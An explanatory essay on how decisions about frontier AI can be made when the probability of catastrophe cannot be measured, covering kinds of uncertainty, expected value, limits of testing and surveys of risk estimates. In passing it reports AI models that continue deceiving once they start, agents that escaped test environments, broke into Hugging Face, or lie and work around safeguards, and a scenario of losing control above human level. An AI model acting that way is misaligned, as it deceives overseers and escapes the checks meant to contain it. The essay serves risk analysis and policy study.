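# Deciding about frontier AI when the risk cannot be pinned down

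## What kinds of uncertainty does a decision about frontier AI face?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can do many kinds of task, so one model can write software, pass a law exam and produce images. In late 2026 the term covers Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and OpenAI's Astra models, but in a few years it will probably cover none of them.

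The harms people fear from frontier AI range from fraud and cyberattacks to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The benefits include uses in healthcare, scientific research and education, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which was written with guidance from over 100 independent experts. Someone has to decide how fast to proceed without an agreed estimate of how likely a bad outcome is.

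### Who decides what, and by when

Four decisions recur over the lifetime of a frontier system. The weights mentioned in the table are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.

| Decision | Who takes it | When the evidence has to be in |
|---|---|---|
| Start a training run | The developer's leadership | The day the run begins, though the developer can still stop it partway |
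| Use the new model inside the company | The developer's leadership | The day staff or automated research systems gain access |
| Release the model | The developer, and a regulator where the law lets it object | Launch day. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall published weights |
| Pause or halt | The developer or a government | No fixed date: doing nothing means carrying on |

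Developers make most of these decisions themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI risk management as largely voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to make parts of it a legal requirement. The European Commission's powers to enforce the EU AI Act, for example, date from 2 August 2026, according to BISI's commentary on the report, also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants US law to go further. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), his proposal would require companies to assess risk before each training run, before internal use and before release, and would let a regulator block a release.

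Outsiders can easily overlook internal use, because a company can put a new model to work on its own research long before any customer sees it. Developers treat it as a separate decision. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has announced a 14-day wait before newly trained AI may help to research future models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI's statement ending the pause on 1 October 2026 covered both training and "internal inference", which means running models in-house.

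Launch dates depend heavily on rivals' launches and investors' expectations. If a regulator hasn't reached a finding by launch day, it has in effect allowed the launch, whatever it intended.

### Chance and ignorance

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), an issue brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, starts from a six-sided die with three faces hidden. Of the three you can see, one has a star and two are blank. The question is whether the next roll will show a star.

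You can't be sure of the answer for two reasons. You cannot tell which face will land upwards, which is aleatory uncertainty, or uncertainty from chance in the process itself. You also don't know what the three hidden faces look like, which is epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty from lack of knowledge. Turning the die over removes the epistemic uncertainty. You then know whether it has one star, two, three or four, so the chance of a star is exactly 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6, but the roll is as random as before. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026), a review of risk-assessment methods, makes the general point that more data may sharpen the estimate of how outcomes vary but does not remove the variation itself.

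Before you turn the die over, you can defend more than one estimate of the chance of a star. One of the three faces you have seen has a star, so 1/3 is a reasonable guess. But the evidence shows only that the chance is between 1/6 and 4/6, bounds that Lohn calls Belief and Plausibility. Someone who quotes only 1/3 hides how much of that figure is guesswork.

AI involves both kinds of uncertainty, chance and ignorance. Lohn cites evidence that models which have begun to deceive continue 85% of the time. Whether a given run falls in the 85% or the 15% is, for now, a matter of chance. We are ignorant of when a model would start to deceive and how society would respond, and repeating runs in the same laboratory setting can't tell us how society would respond. Lohn judges that ignorance dominates the catastrophic risks from AI, and will for some time, because we can't learn about events like human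 extinction from repeated trials, as we could infer a die's hidden faces from a thousand rolls.

The boundary between the two kinds is less firm than the die suggests. A physicist with a high-speed camera and a good model of the throw might predict some rolls, and would then count part of what you call chance as ignorance. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen argued in 2009 that an uncertainty may be aleatory in one model and epistemic in another, in a passage that *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) quotes with approval. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) agrees for many practical cases but holds that the argument has clear limits in fundamental physics. If researchers could tell from a model's internal workings which runs would turn deceptive, the 85% would no longer be a matter of chance, but they mostly can't do this yet. A claim that something is random often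 reflects the limits of current tools, so it is worth checking before basing a decision on it.

### When nobody can supply the probability

The economist Frank Knight drew a different distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for situations where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past statistics, and "uncertainty" for situations so nearly unique that no such group exists. Ordinary cyber intrusions come close to risk in this sense because they happen often enough for an insurer to collect figures. The first AI system able to build its successor without human help would be a case of Knightian uncertainty, because there would be no earlier instances from which to estimate how often control is lost.

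Knight's distinction concerns the basis for assigning probabilities. Policy analysts later needed a term for disputes in which the probabilities are only part of the problem. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study of long-term policy (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), defined deep uncertainty as the condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model of how the main forces interact, the probabilities to put into it, or the value of the possible outcomes.

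Frontier AI meets all of these conditions. On the model, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers it plausible that progress up to 2030 slows, continues at its recent rate or accelerates dramatically because AI speeds up AI research, and each of those futures requires a different model of cause and effect. On the probabilities, Lohn cites a study in which the estimates of a sceptical group and a worried group differed by a factor of 250. On values, people who accept the same forecast can still disagree about how many years of faster medical research would justify a small added chance of extinction.

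"Cannot agree" matters as much as "do not know" in that definition. Even if every member of a committee is confident in their own estimate, the committee faces deep uncertainty when the estimates conflict and no shared evidence can settle the disagreement. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) uses the term more narrowly, for ignorance that people have little hope of ever agreeing how to quantify. The broader definition suits AI better because so much of the dispute is about models and values.

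All of this assumes that somebody can list everything that might happen. But one of the die's hidden faces might show a symbol you have never thought of, rather than a star or a blank. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that frontier AI is in this position. They sort harmful events into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Observed events now include the July 2026 break-in at the company Hugging Face by AI agents. Imagined events include a terrorist using an AI system to design a nerve agent and spreading it through the New York subway, a scenario the paper works through step by step. Nobody can give an example of the third kind, because any event that someone can describe has already been imagined, but such events are likely to come from sources such as a highly capable model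 finding its own method of causing harm.

They compare this with drug safety, where a regulator may not know how often a new medicine will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like and how much harm it does. With AI, the regulator may not know what the harm would look like or how often it would occur. Knight mentioned this possibility in passing when he wrote of events so unexpected by anyone that they hardly count as errors of judgment. An analyst can and should add "something else" to the list, but it is hard to choose a number for it.

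### Credence and expected value

People still produce numbers, as Knight expected. He observed that a person facing a unique case expresses an opinion as so many successes in so many trials, then treats it like any other probability. Such a number is now called a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. The figures that AI researchers quote as their "P(doom)", short for the probability of an AI catastrophe, are credences. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* stresses that such a figure describes the state of mind of the person who gives it, though television audiences tend to hear it as a measurement of the world. The theory requires only that a person's credences be consistent with each other, so someone with a credence of 1/3 that there is a star must have a credence of 2/3 that there is none.

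Credences earn their keep when they enter a calculation. The expected value of an option is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model brings a benefit of 10 if all goes well and a loss of 500 if it leads to catastrophe, while holding it back brings 0. For one person with a credence in catastrophe of 1%, and another with 3%, the release is worth:

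- At 1%: 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 9.9 − 5 = **+4.9**
- At 3%: 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 500 = 9.7 − 15 = **−5.3**

The first person should release the model and the second should hold it back. Neither has made an arithmetic mistake, and there is no data on past catastrophes to show whose credence is closer to the truth.

The same two lines show how each kind of uncertainty affects the calculation. Under Knightian uncertainty, there is no sound basis for the 1%. A dispute over values changes the 10 and the 500. An outcome that nobody has imagined is missing from the sum, and it could just as easily be a benefit as a harm. Pure chance causes the least trouble because expected value is designed to account for it.

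Expected value is easiest to defend as an average over many gambles, where gains in some offset losses in others. Knight found it hard to imagine an intelligent person treating any single gamble as wholly isolated, unless it put their whole fortune or life at stake. A decision about extinction looks much like that exception, which makes expected value harder to defend as a guide to it.

### Irreducible by what date?

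When a decision has a deadline, uncertainty is in practice irreducible if no available analysis can remove it in time. Risk analysts often reserve the word "irreducible" for chance and treat ignorance as something research can cure, but an answer that research will produce in 2029 doesn't help someone who has to decide this Friday. Pilditch (2024) allows for this in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, writing that any number of the sources of uncertainty may be irresolvable for a given decision.

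Some questions will stay open however long we wait. If a company releases a model, nobody can observe what would have happened if it hadn't, so we can only infer the release's exact effect. No experiment will show how much weight the interests of future generations deserve. Many more questions can be answered, but only later. For example, it is uncertain today whether AI helps attackers or defenders more in computer security, but several years of incident records should provide a good deal of evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the resulting problem for policymakers the "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

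The same uncertainty may shrink before one decision is due but not before another. Suppose a developer has just finished a model and doesn't know whether outsiders will find a way past its safeguards that its own testers missed. If it gives a few hundred customers access in January, on its own servers, and decides about general release in March, it will have two months of records showing what people tried and what worked. The records won't catch everything, since a patient attacker can wait for the wider release, but they will reduce the uncertainty before the March decision.

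Now suppose the developer has to decide this week whether to publish the weights. It knows as little as it did in the March case, but outsiders can't start attacking the published version until it is out. By then nobody can recall it, its safeguards are easier to remove, and much of its use happens where the developer cannot see it. The uncertainty is therefore reducible for the March decision but not for this week's.

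Deadlines can also move. In November 2026 Anthropic put off the start of a training run by six weeks, and Amodei said he could delay further "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", as Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Six weeks is long enough to run a test that takes a month, but uncertainty that only a year-long study could resolve will still be irreducible in January.

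Arguments about frontier AI tend to mix three questions: what people know, what to do given what they know, and how a group should make that choice. The invented release shows how these questions differ. Two people may both conclude from the evidence that the probability of the loss is 1%, yet choose differently because one puts the loss at 500 and the other at 5,000. A panel of three may agree that the loss is 500 but have credences of 1%, 1% and 6%. If they vote, they release the model by two to one. If they average their credences first, they get about 2.7%, which lowers the expected value of release to about −3.6, so they withhold the model.

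## Why can further analysis not settle how large the risk is?

The panel whose members had credences of 1%, 1% and 6% would not need to vote or average if a study could show which figure was right. Researchers can come close to this for car accidents and asteroid strikes. For an AI catastrophe they face several obstacles, and more research would help with some much more than others.

### No past cases and no theory

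The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic, and that all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

One way to estimate a risk is induction, or reasoning from past observations. A car insurer looks up the accident records of similar drivers, called a reference class. The estimate might vary by 20% depending on which records the insurer picks, but that is accurate enough to set a premium. Political events are harder to classify. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that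 caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, or lose control of it.

Researchers can also deduce a probability from a theory, as they partly do for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and modeled how often impacts of each size occur, so they can extend the pattern to impacts larger than any on record. They then use nuclear test data and physics to work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has a comparable law connecting small AI failures to large ones. Forecasters have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but that doesn't address loss of control.

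*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains why the theory is missing. Engineers can usually predict how a machine will behave because they designed its parts to do particular things. Developers of current AI systems instead fit billions or trillions of internal values to data, so they have no blueprint of the finished system's logic.

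The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgment. A forecaster with an excellent record might deserve trust without explaining their reasoning, but a good record on elections wouldn't make you believe the same person's forecast that aliens will land next year. Narayanan and Kapoor think human extinction from AI is just as far from the events on which forecasters have been tested. They add that a track record can hide exaggeration of rare risks. They compare a forecaster who always gives the true probability with another who does the same but never goes below 1%. By their calculation, the better forecaster would need around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% likely to have the higher score under a common scoring rule. The same rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives a probability of zero to an event that then happens, so a forecaster with a wide range of guesses has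 a reason to report the high end.

They conclude that such numbers should not inform public policy. In the preface to the essay's October 2026 reissue, they object that policymakers take these particular figures for the output of a validated method. They add that they generally approve of quantitative forecasts and aren't accusing forecasters of bad faith.

This seems largely right as a description of the evidence today. But even if the whole catastrophe has no reference class, some of the steps towards it may have one. For example, AI agents have broken out of test environments more than once, and researchers can count how often that happens and under what conditions. Medicine needed more than a century to develop the vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems for counting the side effects of drugs, as Carpenter and colleagues point out, and the equivalent work for AI has barely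 started.

Insurers also have some practice at estimating losses from events that have never happened. In 2024 a US government programme asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and specified the street corner, wind speed and quantity of explosive. Carpenter and colleagues want teams to write AI scenarios in similar detail and underwriters to estimate the probability of each and the losses it would cause. This would identify more possible harms, but the probabilities would still rest on the underwriters' judgment, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that the process cannot remove the deepest uncertainty.

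Some of the ignorance is easier to remedy. Touzet and colleagues list outside researchers' lack of access to model weights among its causes, and a developer could grant that access immediately.

### Evidence that comes too late

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) says he expects many of the fundamental debates about AI to stay open until it is too late to change course. Irving was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI safety research body, and now holds the same position at Resolution, a research nonprofit. He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He says this figure isn't meant to be precise and reflects how many of those debates remain open. He thinks AI development should pause now.

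Irving gave more of his reasoning in an interview with Reed (2026) for the 80,000 Hours Podcast. While a model is less capable than its supervisors, they can check its work. Irving expects a "phase shift" when models become more capable than the people supervising them, and all the data so far comes from before that point. He gives the example of Sparrow, a model that he and colleagues trained at DeepMind in about 2022. It had learned to answer factual questions without saying racist things. When they also trained it to write poetry, it still answered factual questions well but would write racist poems. Developers who find a fault like that can change the data and train again, but they might not get that chance after a serious enough failure in a superintelligent system.

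The interview also shows that such a question can stay open for years. In about 2018, Irving and Dario Amodei, then colleagues at OpenAI, disagreed about whether a model trained to behave well would continue to do so as it was scaled up. Amodei thought it would, and Irving was less confident. Developers have since built much larger models, but none that could settle whether good behavior would continue beyond human level.

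Irving's argument is strongest if the shift is abrupt. If models overtake people one field at a time, researchers can study supervisors who know less than the system in, say, mathematics before this happens in every field. The argument also depends on timing. Irving expects superintelligence within two to three years but allows that it could take 10 to 20, which would leave time for a great deal of research.

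He thinks some of that research can be done before a superintelligent system exists. Resolution plans to use small experiments and mathematical models to study the problems that arise above human level. The results might show that one family of training methods works and another fails at a particular obstacle, and a developer could then drop the second. How much to trust such a result would depend on how closely the mathematical model resembles the real system.

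Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, is more hopeful, although she too is worried about existential catastrophe. She compares science to a court, which excludes some good evidence to reach findings that everyone can accept. Excluding that evidence slows science down. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much the planet would warm from carbon dioxide emissions, but a scientific consensus took about another 80 years to form.

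AI researchers don't have 80 years, and their results go out of date quickly. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, ran a randomised trial which suggested that AI tools from early 2025 made experienced programmers slightly slower. When METR tried to test tools from late 2025, the experiment broke down because some participants dropped out and others changed which tasks they worked on to avoid working without AI.

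Cotra still thinks there is a chance that a consensus strong enough to motivate serious technical standards will form in time. People used to debate whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run without human approval, and those questions are now settled. The public has seen thousands of examples of agents that lie, cheat or work around safeguards. Scientists also reach agreement by sharing experiences and noticing whose predictions come true, and fast progress in AI could speed up both.

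She doesn't say how large the chance is, but the consensus she has in mind is much easier to reach than agreement on the probability of extinction. Someone who puts that probability at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% can both accept that agents sometimes escape from test environments, so developers should isolate those environments better. Her case is therefore persuasive for standards that deal with present systems, but it is a weaker reply to Irving, because almost all of her examples involve systems that people can still supervise.

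### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a developer runs a model *n* times and it never does the thing the developer is worried about. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of so many clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with this record, statisticians usually look for the value of *p* that would produce it only 5% of the time:

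(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/*n*.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A failure rate of one in a million may not be low enough. If customers gave the model 100 million tasks a day, that rate would mean 100 failures a day. A developer can run three million short conversations, but some agents work on a task for a whole day. Three million of those runs would take a thousand copies of the agent more than eight years.

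The bound holds only if the runs are independent and representative. A tester who writes 20 scenarios and runs each one 150 times has 3,000 runs. But if the model tends to respond to a given scenario the same way every time, the tester learns little more than 20 independent runs would show, and the upper bound is about 14% rather than 0.1%.

Representative runs are even harder to arrange, because the test situations have to match those the model will meet after release. Attackers search for the one prompt in a million that works, then reuse and share it. Carpenter and colleagues describe a RAND exercise, published in 2024, in which researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack and an AI model made little appreciable difference to their plans, and ask whether the same teams would have found a deadlier weapon later, or other ways to use such models. The exercise couldn't show this,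 and developers have released far more capable models since. Similarly, Irving's team would have learned nothing about Sparrow's poems from millions of clean answers to factual questions.

Testers can do better than random sampling by searching for failures deliberately, as an attacker would. The developer can fix any failure they find, but if they find none, a better search might still have found some. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what is happening inside a model, might one day show why a failure can't occur. Touzet and colleagues consider its results limited so far, and doubt that observing a model in the laboratory can give certainty about how it will behave elsewhere. So research can put useful bounds on frequent failures in familiar conditions. It is much less able to bound very rare failures or failures in new conditions, and a catastrophe would probably involve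 one or the other.

The 3/*n* rule also weakens one of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and is right, there is only about a 5% chance that none of them will happen. A few hundred questions about rare events could therefore be enough to identify a forecaster who gives 1% to events whose true probability is one in a million. The figure of a hundred million is so high largely because the imaginary forecasters are tested on events of every probability, very few of them rare. But none of the 300 events could be human extinction, so we would still have to assume that skill at forecasting other rare events carries over to forecasting extinction.

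### When the analysis itself is wrong

A published estimate usually gives the risk on the assumption that the reasoning behind it is sound. *Probing the Improbable* (2010), by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, showed how much risk that assumption can leave out when the disaster is very unlikely, such as a particle collider destroying the Earth.

Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. If X happens, either A is true or it isn't, so the probability of X is the sum of those two cases:

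P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of the second multiplied by the probability of the first given the second. Applying this to each case gives:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. There is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and if it does, the risk is really 1%. Then:

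P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

The total risk is about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the stated risk. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. If the analysts refined their work until the stated risk was one in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

Skilled people do make errors of this kind. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb wrongly assumed that most of the lithium in its fuel would contribute little to the explosion. More precise arithmetic wouldn't have corrected that assumption, and the bomb was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted.

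An independent second analysis helps much more. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk falls to about one in 90 million. But if two teams rely on the same unrepresentative test, their analyses share a flaw, and the second adds less than it seems to.

The weak point of the formula is the 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor note that no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong, or what the risk would be if it were. Analysts have to use their own judgment for both numbers.

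Correcting for the chance that an argument is flawed makes little difference to many of the estimates people quote about AI, such as 5% or 10%. If an argument puts the risk at 5%, but there is a 10% chance that it is flawed and the risk is 10% if it is, the corrected estimate is 5.5%. The correction can also lower an estimate. Someone whose argument leads to a 90% chance of catastrophe, but who sees a 50% chance of a flaw and would otherwise put the risk at 2%, should settle on 46%. The correction is a good reason to distrust anyone who is almost certain of safety or of doom.

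### A risk that depends on the response

The risk from AI depends on what people do, which depends partly on how large they think the risk is, whereas an asteroid's path is the same whatever astronomers publish about it. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, puts the chance of an AI takeover at something like a coin flip if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He hopes we will do better than that, but thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. Irving's coin flip refers to everyone being killed, not to a takeover, and he counts human actions among the things that determine the odds.

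Publishing an estimate of the risk can change the risk. Suppose the risk is 20% without precautions, and each percentage point in the published estimate leads people to take precautions that reduce the risk by one point. If experts publish 20%, the risk falls to zero and their estimate looks wrong. If they publish zero, the risk stays at 20%. Only an estimate of 10% turns out to be accurate, and a government can't learn from it what would happen if the government did more or less than people were going to do anyway.

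Forecasters can avoid most of this problem by stating which policy they assume. A government considering a six-month delay needs two estimates, one with the delay and one without.

This approach can compare two specific AI policies without a baseline in which nobody does any safety work. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay therefore went too far in concluding that the lack of such a baseline made probabilities entirely useless for AI. Climate researchers can describe a future in which nobody tries to cut emissions, but there is no clear equivalent for AI because companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development.

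Other people's decisions are harder to settle by analysis. Irving told Reed that fewer than ten people, including the heads of the companies and a few national leaders, could probably slow AI development if they agreed to do it. If he is right, researchers could estimate what a slowdown would achieve, but the people reading their estimate would decide whether it happens.

### What counts as a loss

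Touzet and colleagues use a standard definition of risk that combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so a dispute about values is also a dispute about how large the risk is, and no experiment can settle it. For example, a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive means 80 million expected deaths. Someone who also counts a hundred trillion people who might otherwise live in the future gets an expected loss of about a trillion lives from the same 1%.

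Narayanan and Kapoor compare the second view to Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God even if God is very unlikely to exist, because the reward would be infinite. They worry that extinction would outweigh everything else, however unlikely it was. But they accept that even a 1% risk to billions of living people would have drastic policy implications. At 1%, a government therefore has reason to act whether or not it counts future generations. At one in a million, the expected loss is 8,000 lives if only people alive today count, and 100 million if the hundred trillion future people count too. The government's decision could then depend on which view it takes.

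Values can also affect the probability, because people have to decide which futures count as a catastrophe. Irving told Reed that if superintelligence goes well, he expects to eventually upload his mind into a machine. He thinks people who choose not to would be essentially irrelevant to the economy, but hopes they would find meaning in family and exploration. Someone else might see that future as a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, and so give a much higher probability of catastrophe than Irving while expecting the same events. Clear definitions can remove that confusion, but they can't settle how much risk a society should accept, which Touzet and colleagues leave to democratic deliberation.

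### Choosing without a number

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and helpful even if the risk is negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development. They reason that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so the burden of proof lies with whoever wants the restriction. For the same reason, they discuss at length why forecasts might be too high and leave aside why they might be too low.

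A government that declines to estimate the risk still has to make a choice. In the earlier invented example, where releasing the model brings either a gain of 10 or a loss of 500, release has a positive expected value only if the probability of catastrophe is below about 2%. A regulator who allows the release without estimating that probability makes the same choice as one who is confident it is below 2%.

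Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that they are following a rule about who has to justify what, and are not relying on an unstated estimate of the risk. This position is coherent, and many legal systems put the burden of proof on the state. But the rule doesn't make the release any safer. The people exposed to the risk could also demand a justification, since they never agreed to bear it.

Another reader of the essay pointed out that the uncertainty also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions are likely to increase the risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident of that. The reader also asked whether policies should be helpful if the risk is high as well as if it is negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case against treating anyone's 10% estimate as a measurement. But to rule out restrictions, they would need evidence of how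 restrictions affect the risk, and there are also few past cases and little theory to show that.

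## How far apart are the estimates, and can they be combined?

Nobody can measure the risk of an AI catastrophe, but thousands of people have estimated it, and their published estimates range from a fraction of 1% to nearly 100%. The estimates differ partly because people disagree about AI, and partly because researchers and journalists have asked different people about different outcomes, with different deadlines or none.

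### Tournaments and surveys

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) estimated the chance of various disasters by 2100 and tried to change each other's minds. The specialists put human extinction from any cause at 6%, and the superforecasters put it at 1%. For a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the specialists said 20% and the superforecasters said 9%. Lohn reports that the median superforecaster put extinction caused by AI alone at 0.38%. The tournament ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the same people might answer differently now.

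In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers answers from May and June 2026, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%. Newspapers could describe both 70% and 0.38% as superforecasters' estimates of "AI risk", but the 0.38% is for human extinction, a far more extreme outcome.

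AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals. About 10% replied, and the group analysed 1,580 of the replies.

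The main question was how likely it is that progress in AI will lead to human extinction, or to a loss of human power that is "similarly permanent and severe". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces this wording from the 2023 round. The question has no deadline, and it includes outcomes in which people survive but lose all control of their future.

In 2024 the median survey answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. According to the commentator Richard Hanania, a quarter of respondents said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more, with some answers as high as 100%. Those high answers pull the mean well above the median, so anyone who quotes a single figure from the survey has chosen a way of combining the answers.

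The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and when many choose 5% or 10%, a small change in opinion can move the median from one to the other. The mean is probably the better guide to how much researchers' views changed.

It is harder to know whom the respondents represent. Nine in ten of the people invited did not reply, and those who worry about AI may have been more or less likely to reply than others. AI Impacts thinks the sample underrepresents researchers at frontier companies, because those companies now publish less in the places where it found addresses. The answers also predate what AI agents did in 2025 and 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face.

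Estimates can depend heavily on who is asked. When the audience at a public event at Harvard answered an adapted version of the same question, the median fell in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to who chooses to attend such events. The two surveys were also more than two years apart, and the Harvard version offered ranges instead of a blank space. It also added a bracketed note containing the word "unimpeded", which may have led people to imagine AI development without further safeguards.

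### Individuals' figures

Most of the risk estimates in the news come from individuals. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team there, supported him and gave his own estimate. Reporters then gathered other people's estimates, often leaving out the conditions attached to them.

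People are estimating the chances of different outcomes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some people use "doom" for literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes Dario Amodei's 25% alongside estimates of extinction, but his figure is for the chance that things go "really, really badly".

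The deadline attached to an estimate is also easy to lose. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives Hubinger's estimate as the chance of extinction "within the next decade", but the summary at the top says "this decade", which ends about six years sooner. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) is more careful, noting that Irving gave no time horizon for his 50% and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly assumed no regulation and no coordinated slowdown.

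Reporters also hear mostly from people who want to talk about the risk. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his figure in an interview series by the nonprofit Palisade Research. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits they are not a representative sample.

| Person | Estimate | Outcome and conditions | Reported by |
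|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom" | Axios |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Geoffrey Irving, Resolution | About 50% | Extinction, no deadline | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Axios |
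| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20% | Extinction | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Extinction within ten years | Los Angeles Times |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Extinction | SMARTmania |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | No number | "Doom" is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Axios |

Hinton himself says that anyone who gives such a number is making a wild guess. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Most of the figures in the table are not falsifiable. If humanity survives to 2036, Hubinger's estimate of just over 10% will look no worse than an estimate of 1%. Williams's 70% within three years is easier to test, but only if governments and companies do nothing to slow AI in the meantime.

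### The wording changes the answer

AI Impacts also asked in two ways when AI will reach certain milestones. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and a 50% chance that every occupation will be automatable by 2098. These dates should be close together, because a machine that does every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. AI Impacts said it doesn't know why they are 56 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports an even larger gap, of more than 69 years, in the 2023 round.

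Answers to the extinction question vary less. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents to the 2023 survey gave at least a 10% chance of such an outcome, depending on which version of the question they answered.

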